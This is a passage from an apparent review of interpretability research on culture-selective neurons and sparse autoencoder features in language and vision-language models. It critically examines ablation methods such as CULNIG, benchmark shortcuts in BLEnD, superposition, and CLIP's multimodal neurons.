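The two groups also disagree about what the neurons' position means. Namazifard and Galke take the concentration in upper layers as a sign of high-level meaning, which agrees with what Geva and colleagues found in the upper layers of a model trained on English text. But upper layers may have another function in multilingual models. Yamamoto and colleagues cite research in which models convert text from any language into a shared representation in the early layers, process its meaning in the middle layers, and convert the result back into a particular language near the end. Because they found CAPE's neurons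 in the very early and upper layers, they hypothesise that these neurons respond mainly to token patterns specific to the target culture. With their own method, they found culture neurons in shallow to middle layers.

### Changing the culture while keeping the language

Subtraction is necessary only because culture and language always change together in MUREL. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied them separately in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*. They translated BLEnD's short-answer questions so that a model answered questions about China and questions about the United States, each in both Chinese and English. They did the same for Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Persian and Sundanese, a language of West Java.

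Across eight models, accuracy on questions about China was on average 8.8 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English. On questions about Indonesia, it was 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. On questions about Iran, it was about one point lower in Persian, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models with little or no Persian in their training data.

They then looked for neurons that could explain the advantage in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each question, they recorded the five most active neurons in every layer while the model produced its answer. They called a neuron specialised for Chinese if it was in this group when the question was in Chinese but not when the same question was in English:

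share of specialised neurons = (neurons active in Chinese only) / (all neurons active in Chinese)

They calculated this share separately for questions about the United States and about China. A neuron that fires on all Chinese text raises both shares equally, so a difference between them must come from something else. In this respect, the comparison is better than subtracting one corpus from another.

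The share was usually higher for the local culture when the model also answered better in the local language. This was true of Chinese and Korean in both models, and of Indonesian and Persian in Llama-3-8B. The share was lower for the local culture when the local language gave no such advantage, as with Sundanese in both models and Persian in Qwen2.5-7B. Spanish was an exception, which Ying and colleagues attribute to its similarity to English. They suggest that the specialised neurons give a model access to knowledge that it can't fully reach in English.

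A simpler explanation is that the neurons respond to the words in the answers. The researchers recorded neurons only while the model was answering, and answers about the United States may contain more English words. For example, an answer in Chinese about American sport might include "NFL" in Latin letters, while one about Chinese food would be entirely in Chinese characters. The second answer would then activate more neurons for Chinese text, even if neither answer required specialised knowledge.

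The share also seems to rise with a model's general command of other languages. It was 57% in Llama-3-8B and 67% in Llama-3.1-8B, a version with better multilingual training. Ying and colleagues propose using it to track multilingual ability during training. If it does track that general ability, it would be a poor measure of cultural knowledge in particular. They did not test whether switching off the specialised neurons harmed answers about the local culture more than other answers. Their results show that the prompt's language and its cultural content interact, but not that the neurons involved store facts.

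### English-only prompts

Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking every question in English, as Zhao and colleagues did with vision-language models and Yamamoto and colleagues did for their multiple-choice questions. The grammar and script are then the same for every culture, so neurons that respond to Persian or Chinese text are much less likely to be mistaken for culture-selective ones.

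English prompts also make the ablation results easier to interpret, because damage to a model's Chinese lowers its accuracy on Chinese questions about any topic. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* showed this effect with primary-school maths problems translated into five languages. Disabling the neurons that LAPE had assigned to a language in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on problems in that language by an average of 7.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points on problems in other languages. These problems did not test cultural knowledge, so a similar drop on Chinese questions about Chinese customs would be weak evidence that the neurons stored anything about those customs.

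However, if Chinese questions help a model recall facts that it rarely recalls in English, as the results of Ying and colleagues suggest, a control that uses English prompts will miss the neurons that retrieve those facts. This could explain why CAPE's neurons had so little effect on the English benchmarks. It doesn't explain why removing the pure neurons also had little effect on perplexity, since the MUREL texts are in the local languages.

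One way to reduce this drawback is to find neurons with English questions and test them in other languages. Yamamoto and colleagues did this with neurons selected for cultural understanding in general, testing them on BLEnD's short-answer questions in each culture's local language. In gemma-3-12b-it, ablating these neurons lowered accuracy from 51.1% to 42.8%, while ablating random neurons lowered it to 49.1%. Ablating the selected neurons also lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones in the other five models. Neurons that only helped to process English could hardly cause this pattern. But because the selected neurons serve many cultures, the result doesn't show that a model represents Iranian culture separately from the Persian language.

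The local names that remain in translated questions are also traces of the original language. Even in Latin letters, "tilgul" is recognisably Indian and "ghormeh sabzi" (a herb stew) is recognisably Persian. A model trained on many recipes and messages in romanised Hindi or Persian can learn the typical letter combinations of these languages. A neuron that responds to those combinations would be detecting a surface cue, even though every question is in English.

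Such words could matter more in text-only tests than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where image tokens dominate the scores. They are also hard to remove without changing what a question tests. If the options in the tilgul question described the four festivals instead of naming them, the Indian spellings would be gone, but the descriptions might give away the answer, and the model would no longer need to know the festival's name.

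## Country names and answer format in text questions

When every question is in English, the most obvious remaining cue to a culture is the country's name, which appears in all of BLEnD's multiple-choice questions. A neuron that only detected the word "Iran" would be active on every Iranian question, and removing it might stop the model from identifying which country the question was about. Other neurons could affect the model's answers because they help it choose between options A to D, regardless of culture.

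Yamamoto and colleagues tried to exclude both kinds of neuron before ablating any. They presented their method, CULNIG (culture neuron identification pipeline with gradient-based scoring), at ICLR 2026. It identifies culture-general neurons, which contribute to answers about many cultures, and culture-specific neurons, which contribute mainly to answers about one country.

### Estimating the effect of a neuron

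The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to set it to zero and see how far the probability of the correct answer falls. In gemma-3-12b-it, this would take more than a million runs per question, one for each neuron. CULNIG instead estimates all the effects from a single run.

Let a be a neuron's activation at one token, and let P(u) be the probability that the model would give the correct answer if the activation were u. The gradient P′(a) is the slope of this curve at the actual activation. Treating the curve as a straight line with that slope gives:

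P(0) ≈ P(a) − a × P′(a)

The neuron's score s is therefore an estimate of the probability lost by zeroing it:

s = a × P′(a) ≈ P(a) − P(0)

If the activation is 2 and the slope is 0.03, the score is 0.06. Zeroing the neuron should then lower the probability from, say, 0.70 to 0.64. An activation of −2 with a slope of −0.03 gives the same score, but a method based on activation probability would count that neuron as inactive.

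Dai and colleagues' attribution score tracks how the probability of the correct answer changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. CULNIG uses only the slope at the actual value, which takes less compute but is less accurate where the curve bends, as it does when the probability nears 1. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the log-odds of the correct answer, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.98. Zeroing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.48, but CULNIG's estimate would be only 0.07 because the curve is so flat at 0.98.

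CULNIG takes a neuron's highest score at any token in each question and adds these scores up, giving more weight to questions where the model assigned the correct answer a high probability, P. Yamamoto and colleagues reason that confident answers contain more reliable information. But the flattening works against this aim. If a neuron shifts the log-odds by the same small amount on every question, each question's share of the total is proportional to P²(1 − P), which is largest when P is two thirds and about 15 times smaller when P is 0.99. The questions a model answers correctly with near certainty therefore have little influence on which neurons CULNIG selects.

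Taking the highest score also departs from the derivation. Ablation zeroes a neuron at every token, so the matching estimate would be the sum of its scores over all tokens. When the researchers averaged the scores over tokens, which is close to using the sum, ablating the selected neurons lowered gemma-3-12b-it's accuracy on BLEnD only from 64.2% to 59.5%. Ablating neurons selected by their highest score lowered it to 37.9%. The researchers suggest that only some tokens carry cultural content, so an average hides it. That is plausible, but using the highest score would also favor a neuron that responds to a single revealing word.

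### Filtering out format and country names

CULNIG first removes neurons that help with the task in general, by subtracting each neuron's score on a control prompt from its score on the full prompt. For example, one BLEnD question asks for a common snack for preschool children in the UK and offers cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. The control keeps the four options and the instructions for the answer format but leaves out the question. A neuron that helps the model reply with a single letter, or one that makes it favour a famous food whatever the question is, should score about the same on both prompts, so the subtraction leaves little. But a neuron that helps the model understand questions of any kind can keep its score, because the control contains no question.

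The subtraction also fails to remove neurons that respond to the country's name, since the name disappears along with the question. The researchers therefore used ChatGPT to write CountryRC, a set of 50 short reading exercises that they filled in with different country names. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one, and works there over the summer. The model has to say which country he went to, which requires picking out the right name from the text but no knowledge of the country. CULNIG uses half of the exercises to filter neurons, discarding any that score in the top 1%, and keeps the other half for testing.

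For culture-specific neurons, there is a further filter. CULNIG calculates the neuron's score separately for each of BLEnD's 16 countries and regions and converts the score for country c into a z-score:

z = (score for c − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

It keeps the neuron only if z is at least 0.5, which is a lenient threshold. If a neuron's scores for the 16 places followed a bell curve, the neuron would pass for about five of them, so "specific" means only that the neuron matters more for that place than it does on average.

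### Accuracy after ablation

Yamamoto and colleagues used 12,701 question items about food, work and sport to select neurons, and 10,331 items about education, family and holidays to test the models. This rules out neurons that help only with the topics used to select them. The table shows percent accuracy for the intact model, the model with the culture-general neurons ablated, and the model with the same number of random neurons ablated (averaged over ten draws). CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question.

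| Model | BLEnD: intact / general / random | CulturalBench: intact / general / random | CommonsenseQA: intact / general / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 64.2 / 37.9 / 63.6 | 78.1 / 62.0 / 77.3 | 79.7 / 75.1 / 79.2 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 61.4 / 40.0 / 62.2 | 81.3 / 69.8 / 78.3 | 80.9 / 79.3 / 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 / 35.8 / 65.5 | 76.9 / 57.1 / 76.0 | 81.8 / 75.2 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.2 / 32.2 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 36.9 / 67.3 | 76.7 / 52.0 / 72.8 |
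| phi-4 | 63.9 / 35.1 / 63.3 | 78.3 / 57.7 / 76.9 | 80.4 / 70.6 / 78.9 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 58.0 / 35.5 / 57.6 | 71.7 / 56.8 / 71.1 | 79.7 / 71.9 / 78.9 |

The effects are much larger than those in vision-language models. In gemma-3-12b-it, ablating 8,087 neurons, less than 1% of the total, removed 67% of the model's advantage over guessing on BLEnD, 30% on CulturalBench and 8% on CommonsenseQA. The difference between the two culture benchmarks suggests that some of the neurons help with BLEnD's particular kind of question. The BLEnD test items cover new topics, but they have the same format, 16 places and way of choosing wrong options as the items used to select the neurons.

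The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 25 points, or 44% of its advantage over guessing. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some CommonsenseQA questions involve culture, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. Such questions may explain the 4.6 points that gemma-3-12b-it lost, but they hardly explain Llama's 25-point loss on the same test. Llama's accuracy on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, also fell from 64.4% to 48.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Random ablation lowered it to 55.8%, so this model is also easier to damage in general.

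A single random draw of neurons is not enough for comparison, because accuracy after ablation can vary widely between draws. In gemma-3-27b-it, accuracy on CulturalBench after random ablation had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across ten draws, compared with 0.3 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Because of this variation, the 11.6-point drop on CulturalBench from ablating the larger model's culture-general neurons was not statistically significant, although the drop on BLEnD was.

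None of the comparison tasks tests facts that are both hard to guess and unrelated to culture, such as the chemical symbol for tungsten. QNLI and MRPC (which tests whether two sentences have the same meaning) include all the necessary information in the text. CommonsenseQA tests what the model remembers, but mostly common knowledge. Disabling neurons that help recall rarer facts of every kind could therefore lower scores a lot on the culture benchmarks and only a little on these tasks.

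### Other formats and values

On BLEnD's short-answer questions in local languages, some models lost more accuracy than gemma-3-12b-it did. Ablating the culture-selective neurons lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 47.7% to 36.0% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 43.9% to 20.6%. Random ablation lowered them only to 46.3% and 39.4%. These questions have no answer options, so the neurons must do more than help a model choose between letters.

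Ablation also lowered scores on etiquette questions, but less consistently on questions about values. On NormAd's stories about acceptable behaviour, the drops were statistically significant in five of the six models. On WorldValuesBench, where a model predicts the most common survey answer in a country, ablation lowered gemma-3-12b-it's score from 64.1 to 58.5 but raised the scores of phi-4 and Falcon3-10B-Instruct by more than a point.

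Yamamoto and colleagues then used NormAd instead of BLEnD to select a second set of neurons. The two sets had about 8,000 neurons each and shared 1,347, far more than the 80 or so expected by chance. Ablating the neurons found only with BLEnD lowered accuracy on NormAd from 55.4% to 51.1%, and the researchers concluded that the same neurons can encode both knowledge and values. The reverse effect was weaker, as ablating the neurons found only with NormAd lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on BLEnD, compared with 4.9 on NormAd. These neurons may encode rules of etiquette, or they may help the model classify a story as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral.

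A training experiment gives some further support. The researchers trained gemma-3-12b-it on QNLI or MRPC, updating only about 10% of its parameters. Accuracy on culture questions fell when they updated the MLP blocks with the most culture-general neurons, all in layers 7 to 14, but hardly changed when they updated parts of the model without such neurons. With a lower learning rate, neither choice had much effect. The parts without culture neurons were mainly attention blocks and MLP blocks near the end of the model, so the result could also mean that middle MLP blocks hold knowledge of all kinds.

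### What the filters removed

Both filters made a difference, though not always as intended. Without the question-removed control, ablation hurt gemma-3-12b-it about as much on BLEnD and CulturalBench, but accuracy fell to 70.1% instead of 75.1% on CommonsenseQA, and to 67.5% instead of 72.8% on QNLI. Subtracting the control therefore kept some neurons that the model uses for other tasks from being ablated.

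The CountryRC filter mattered most in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and phi-4. Without it, ablation reduced accuracy on the remaining CountryRC exercises from 100% to zero in Llama and to 0.13% in phi-4. Accuracy after ablation was 96% in Llama and 100% in phi-4 when the filter was used. The filter changed the other four models' scores by less than 1.5 points. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as confirmation that the filter removes superficial neurons that respond to country names.

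But a model that had only lost the ability to detect the country's name should still score about 25% by guessing among the four options, not zero. The ablated models may have stopped giving valid answers, or they may have consistently chosen the wrong country. So some of the neurons that the filter removed from Llama and phi-4 probably do something more basic than detect a name.

The neuron counts support this reading. In gemma-3-12b-it, the thresholds imply a starting set of about 8,160 neurons. After the question-removed control, the CountryRC filter removed only about 70 of these, roughly the overlap expected by chance. Without that control, it removed about 1,670. Most of the high-scoring neurons shared by BLEnD and CountryRC must therefore also have been useful when the prompt contained no question and no country, which suggests that they help handle the options rather than recognise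 countries. In phi-4, the filter removed about 335 neurons, and leaving them in the set was enough to destroy the model's performance on a simple reading exercise.

After filtering, the results for five of the six models are hard to explain by an inability to read country names or to answer in the required format. CountryRC requires both abilities, and the ablated models got at least 99.6% of its exercises right.

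### Effects on related cultures

Ablating a country's culture-specific neurons reduced accuracy most, on average, on BLEnD questions about that country. Yamamoto and colleagues ranked the 16 places by how much accuracy they lost, with the largest loss first, and averaged the ranks over all six models. When they ablated Mexico's neurons, Mexico had an average rank of 1.2 and Spain came second with 3.8. When they ablated Indonesia's neurons, Indonesia had 1.2 and West Java, which is part of Indonesia, had 2.0. They conclude that the neurons also support knowledge of related cultures.

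Some places lose accuracy easily whichever neurons are ablated, and the ranks don't correct for this. Spain's average rank is 5.8 for other countries' neurons, while Ethiopia's is 12.9, perhaps because the models know little about Ethiopia. China's neurons affected Spain as strongly as Mexico's did, with an average rank of 3.7, although China and Spain are not closely related. The link between Indonesia and West Java is more convincing, since West Java's average rank for other countries' neurons is 8.5.

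North Korea ranks about 12th when the neurons come from other countries, but South Korea's neurons raise North Korea's average rank to 6.5. Either shared customs or the word "Korea", which appears in the questions about both countries, could explain this. The CountryRC filter does not rule out an effect of the word, because a neuron can respond to a country's name without being necessary for copying it.

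On NormAd, the researchers found no clear relationship between the country whose neurons were suppressed and the country that lost the most accuracy. Culture-general neurons may help a model judge behaviour, but there is little sign that the neurons selected for Iran, for example, hold Iranian rules of etiquette. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing Indonesia's neurons lowered accuracy on BLEnD for every culture, and the researchers suggest that these neurons may be important for the benchmark task itself.

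### Associations between words and countries

CountryRC tests whether a model can copy a country's name, and it would work just as well with an invented country. A neuron that responds to "Mexico" by making "taco" more likely doesn't help with that task, so the filter would probably keep it. The same neuron could help a lot on BLEnD because of how the benchmark's wrong options are chosen.

Myung and colleagues took the wrong options from other countries' answers that had at least two votes. They used GPT-4 to exclude any candidate that matched an answer from the target country or was a broader or narrower term for one. If too few candidates remained, GPT-4 made up the rest. This screening prevents a question from having two right answers, but it also means that the correct option is usually the only one that respondents connected with the target country.

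When asked about popular street food, people most often named tacos in Mexico, doner kebab in Azerbaijan, tofu rice in North Korea and pita gyro in Greece. If a question about Mexico offered these four foods, a model could choose tacos because the words "taco" and "Mexico" often appear together, without knowing what Mexicans eat in the street. It could give the same answer if the question were about wedding food.

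This shortcut works better on some questions than others. None of the four snacks in the question about British preschool children is distinctively British, and many BLEnD answers about sport, such as basketball or swimming, are equally ordinary. Yamamoto and colleagues do not report separate results for questions with distinctive answers and those with ordinary ones, so it is unknown how much of the damage comes from lost associations.

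Other benchmarks allow similar shortcuts. One question in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers rakı and whiskey. Another asks where the speaker probably lives, with Chicago and Istanbul as the options. Given that the speaker is in Turkey, a model can answer both by simple word association.

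The link between tacos and Mexico, like the one between tilgul and India, is stored knowledge, but it is shallow. The short-answer questions are better evidence of deeper knowledge because they give the model no options to match with the country. Even so, a model can answer them with a stereotype instead of a specific fact. Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 often answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a famous local dish, regardless of the question. This answer is wrong for most questions but will sometimes be right.

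NormAd is harder to solve this way, since a story about visiting someone's home may contain no words typical of the country. The losses on NormAd therefore suggest that the culture-general neurons do more than link countries with famous foods. But the losses are modest. Gemma-3-12b-it lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing on NormAd, compared with two thirds on BLEnD.

*No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) shows that questions become harder when knowing the place is not enough. Its Indonesian questions require a model to work out which province a description refers to and then choose the right cultural answer. The strongest models tested got only the province right six to ten times as often as they got only the final answer right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 all placed a pregnancy ceremony from Aceh in the eighth month instead of the third, which is close to the seventh-month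 traditions common elsewhere. These models could connect a description with a province and still lack the local fact or fail to use it.

That last distinction also applies to ablation. *The Culture Within* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that something else has overridden it. If an ablated model stops choosing tacos for Mexico, it may have lost the association, or it may still have it but give it too little weight against the other options.

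### Scores on individual questions

Yamamoto and colleagues argue against a general cultural signal because the top culture-general neuron helps with only 29% of items and the top Iran-specific neuron with only 38%. Two other culture-general neurons, from the middle and the bottom of the ranking, had positive scores on 20% to 30% of items. The items with high scores came from all three topics and many countries.

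A neuron that responds to particular words could easily produce such figures, because many BLEnD questions ask what is "common", "popular" or "famous" in a country, whether they are about snacks, sports or athletes. A neuron that helps the model interpret "most popular" would have positive scores across topics and countries, but only on the questions that contain the phrase. Zou, Jiao and Hu argue in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that individual neurons often mix cultural knowledge with such surface-level cues.

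The percentages also count some facts more than once. The researchers included up to five versions of each question, with different sets of options and often the same correct answer. A neuron that links Iran with one popular food could therefore have positive scores on five items from that one association.

The top Iran-specific neuron had high scores on questions about both Iran and Azerbaijan, and the top South Korea-specific neuron had high scores on questions about both Koreas. The two Koreas' names share a word, but Iran's and Azerbaijan's do not, so the Iran-specific neuron must respond to something else. That could be shared customs or foods, or just the names of those foods.

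The percentages also don't rule out a culture-identity signal, because CULNIG's score measures whether a neuron makes the correct answer more likely, not whether the neuron is active. Suppose a neuron is active on every Iranian question and makes whichever option seems most typically Iranian more likely. Its score would be positive when the correct answer is a stereotype and could be negative when the answer is something ordinary, such as football. A positive score on 38% of the questions would then reflect how often the stereotype is right. Recording the neuron's activation on each question would help show whether this is the case.

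Numerical precision may also partly explain the low percentages. A neuron's score on an item is its highest over all tokens, so even small random effects should make it positive on most items. The low percentages therefore suggest that many scores were exactly zero or that the effects were consistently negative. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the slope of the probability curve is close to zero and may be rounded to zero. A signal that helped on every question would then have positive scores only where the model was less sure.

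A culture-identity signal could also be spread over many neurons, each contributing to only some answers. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found vectors that make a model's answers more local when researchers add them to its activations. A single vector worked across languages and tasks, as a general signal about cultural context would. A model with such a signal can also store facts about each culture. Examining a handful of neurons one at a time cannot show how much of the damage from ablating 8,087 of them comes from losing the signal and how much from losing the facts.

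## Whether selectivity survives a change of wording or medium

A neuron that responds only to the word "taco" should not respond to a photograph of the dish, and the reverse holds for a neuron that responds only to how a taco looks. A neuron that responds to both is invariant to the change of medium. Its selectivity is harder to explain by a single surface cue, because photographs, drawings, written names and paraphrases have few surface cues in common.

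### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The best-known invariant neurons come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with the text around them. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported neurons that respond to one theme in several forms. OpenAI's own account of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, describes one that fires on a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or in a drawing. The researchers identified such themes by looking at the images that activated a neuron most and by generating images that maximised its activation.

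Some of these neurons respond to geographic regions and are forerunners of today's culture-selective neurons. The inputs that activate them are not always connected by factual knowledge. The researchers found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. Neurons also fire, though more weakly, for things related to their main theme. *Dynamically Typed #63*, a newsletter issue about the paper, gives the example of a Barack Obama neuron that fires for Michelle Obama.

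The same research shows how a neuron can be invariant without being abstract. CLIP's finance neuron responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire, and handwritten text in a photograph was often enough to fool the model. The neuron could therefore be combining two simple detectors, one for a shape and one for a string of characters. Similarly, a neuron that responds to torii gates, Japanese lettering and the word "Japan" may be passing a test with three kinds of input by detecting three surface cues.

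OpenAI's researchers also could not find a San Francisco neuron in CLIP, although the model often recognised photographs taken in the city and sometimes even identified the neighbourhood. The information did not break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city" either. The researchers believe that CLIP represents San Francisco as a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form. A search for selective neurons can therefore miss something that the model represents well.

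*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later extended the finding to a transformer language model that was trained only on text and then given images through an added component. Some of the model's MLP neurons respond to particular image features and make related words more likely as the next token.

In a VLM, some of the invariance may come from the vision encoder, which in the LLaVA models is a version of CLIP. If the encoder already produces similar vectors for a photograph and a drawing of a sari, a decoder neuron can respond to both without doing any of the abstraction itself. Zhao and colleagues selected and tested their neurons on CVQA photographs, and no one appears to have published a test of whether those neurons also respond to drawings or to names alone.

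The closest evidence from VLMs comes from changing the task instead of the medium. *From Heads to Neurons* used 12,000 photographs that people had annotated for four tasks: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching images with text. Only the instruction changed between tasks for each image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking neurons that mattered for several tasks generally reduced performance more than masking neurons that mattered for one. These shared neurons support general visual skills, so stability across task formats may not indicate cultural knowledge.

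A neuron's apparent role can depend on whether the test images contain words. When the photographs contained visible text, captioning suffered most when the researchers disabled a group of neurons that overlapped with those for reading text. After they removed the text from the images, captioning suffered most when they disabled a group it shared with question answering.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

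Invariance tests assume that a neuron's responses share a theme, but many neurons respond to things that appear to have nothing in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron fired strongly on lipstick and wild boars, and another on hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. The third responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. If the test images for one culture happened to include many clocks, the third neuron could look culture-selective.

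One reason for such mixtures is that a network can represent a concept as a direction across several neurons. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and no activation function, and that it represents festivals by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and weddings by (0.6, −0.8). A festival at strength 1 gives the first neuron an activation of 0.8, and a wedding gives it 0.6. The first neuron therefore responds to both, although the directions are perpendicular and later layers can tell the two apart perfectly. To measure how strongly the vector represents a festival, they only need to compute:

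festival strength = 0.8 × (neuron 1) + 0.6 × (neuron 2)

This gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for the festival and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the wedding. Setting the first neuron to zero weakens both concepts without removing either. It lowers the festival strength from 1 to 0.36 and, when the wedding is the active concept instead, lowers the wedding strength from 1 to 0.64.

Superposition occurs when a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. If the two neurons also represent football, with the direction (0, 1), the three directions can't all be perpendicular. An input only about football then gives a festival strength of 0.6. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) points out that superposition makes it unclear whether an activation reflects the concept of interest or interference from other signals. This interference does little harm to the network if the concepts rarely occur together.

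Activation functions such as the one in an MLP block encourage a network to align concepts with individual neurons, but a single neuron can still respond to several concepts. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe this polysemanticity as widespread in language models and argue that one short explanation per neuron hides it. Their method groups a neuron's activating inputs by meaning and revises each explanation by checking it against the neuron's activations. The resulting explanations matched those activations significantly better than explanations written in a single pass.

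A culture-selective neuron may encode several things, and its high selectivity score and the effect of ablating it need not come from the same one. For example, a neuron might score highly because it fires on brightly coloured cloth in Indian photographs, but contribute to correct answers because it also helps process transliterated names. An explanation based on the photographs that activate it most would then describe the cloth and miss the name processing that accounts for the ablation result.

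*From Heads to Neurons* provides indirect evidence that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance. Masking the 1% of neurons with the lowest activation entropy improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's question-answering performance by 2.4% in relative terms. Masking the same number of neurons selected by their contribution to the answer lowered it by 36.5%. The paper suggests that polysemantic activity is one reason for this mismatch.

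### Sparse autoencoder features for culture

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the mixed concepts. It takes a vector x of activations and computes a much longer list of numbers, f, from which it rebuilds the vector:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here W, D, b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. In the example with two neurons, an ideal SAE would have three features, one each for festivals, weddings and football.

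Zou and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) apply this approach to culture. To avoid the mixture of knowledge and surface cues that they see in individual neurons, they score SAE features for their association with a culture. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) inspired the score. Zou and colleagues report that their cultural features stay stable across paraphrases and task formats.

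This stability is better evidence than a high score on one benchmark. For example, a feature that responded to BLEnD's frequent phrase "most popular" should lose its selectivity when a paraphrase avoids the phrase. But stability can rule out only the cues that the paraphrases change. Most rewordings of a question about wedding food in Iran keep the word "Iran", and so does a switch from multiple choice to a short answer, so a feature that detected only the country's name would be stable under both changes. Replacing "Iran" with "the country whose capital is Tehran" would be a harder test, though a culture-identity signal could still pass it.

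A more general objection to SAE features is that SAEs trained on the same data learn different ones. Earlier research showed this, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds on it. If a second SAE for the same layer had no feature for Iran, the first one's feature would be partly a product of its training run. Searching several SAEs would test for this, and a feature that appears in only one of them shouldn't count as a finding about the language model.

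SAE features can also be easier to interpret than to use for steering a model. A 2025 conference paper, cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering language models. *The Culture Within* reports a similar gap for culture, with SAE features predicting a model's response much better than they controlled it. The reconstruction error was also large in that study. If the reconstruction leaves out much of the original activation, the features describe only part of what the model computes, and some of its cultural knowledge may be in the missing part.

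A feature can be active in every version of a question but affect the answer in only some of them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found this kind of discrepancy in spatial reasoning. Different languages shared some of the top SAE features when the researchers ranked features by how often they were active, but the overlap was substantially lower when they ranked them by causal contribution. An invariance test for culture should therefore compare effects as well as activity. Yamamoto and colleagues come closer to such a test, since ablating the neurons they identified also lowered accuracy in other task formats.

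*Language over Content* (2025) criticises SAEs for lacking "input invariance", meaning that SAE analyses describe how a model processed particular inputs and don't support general conclusions about its behaviour. This is a different issue from whether a feature stays selective when the wording or medium changes. To study cultural questions, the paper uses transcoders, which break down the computation an MLP block performs instead of rebuilding one vector of activations. This makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another, but it doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to a festival in every medium.

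### Invariance and the culture-identity signal

A neuron or SAE feature that responds consistently across wordings and media probably doesn't detect a single surface cue. But a unit that signals which culture an input concerns should respond even more consistently than one that stores a fact, since a stored fact may be retrievable with only one spelling of a name. A unit that signals "India" should respond to a photograph of tilgul, a drawing of a sari, the word "Diwali" and a paraphrased question about Mumbai.

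A made-up calculation shows the effect on the evidence. Suppose that a selective unit is equally likely to be a single-cue detector, a culture-identity signal or part of a stored fact. Suppose also that the chances of these three responding to a photograph, a drawing, a name and a paraphrase are 5%, 90% and 60%. For a unit that responds to all four, the probability of a culture-identity signal is:

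0.90 / (0.05 + 0.90 + 0.60) ≈ 0.58

The probability of a stored fact is about 0.39, and that of a single-cue detector is only 0.03. The test has nearly ruled out a single-cue detector, but it has made a culture-identity signal more likely than a stored fact. The numbers are arbitrary, but the order will be the same whenever an identity signal passes the test more easily than a stored fact does.

A unit would support the stored-knowledge explanation only if it were also narrow, responding to tilgul in every medium but not to saris or other Indian sweets. A unit that fails an invariance test could still store knowledge, because a model may hold a fact in a form that only certain wordings retrieve.

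### Knowledge of myths that models fail to name

A model can also represent something about a culture without expressing it in its answers. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) conclude that 18 open models, with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, represent cultural differences in mythology well but lose them when they produce an answer.

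The researchers took 27 roles from a standard index of folk motifs, such as "the supreme sky god", and listed who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese. They then compared three measurements:

- For the probe, a model read a sentence that said a named figure embodies a role, without mentioning the culture. The researchers averaged the activations over the name and trained a simple linear classifier to predict which of the ten cultures the figure came from.
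- In the selection task, the model saw the culture and the role and had to choose among ten names, one from each tradition.
- In the generation task, the model saw the culture and the role and had to produce the name itself.

The table shows percent accuracy for four of the models and the average over all 18.

| Model | Probe | Selection | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88 | 74 | 25 |
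| Phi-4 | 86 | 86 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 69 | 95 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 95 | 35 |
| Average of 18 models | 79 | 67 | 26 |

For an average of 65% of the figures, the probe identified the culture but the model failed to produce the name. These cases, which Chelombitko and colleagues call "decoding-suppressed", were the most common outcome in every model. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on both the probe and the selection task, so it does not explain why those scores are so much higher than the generation scores.

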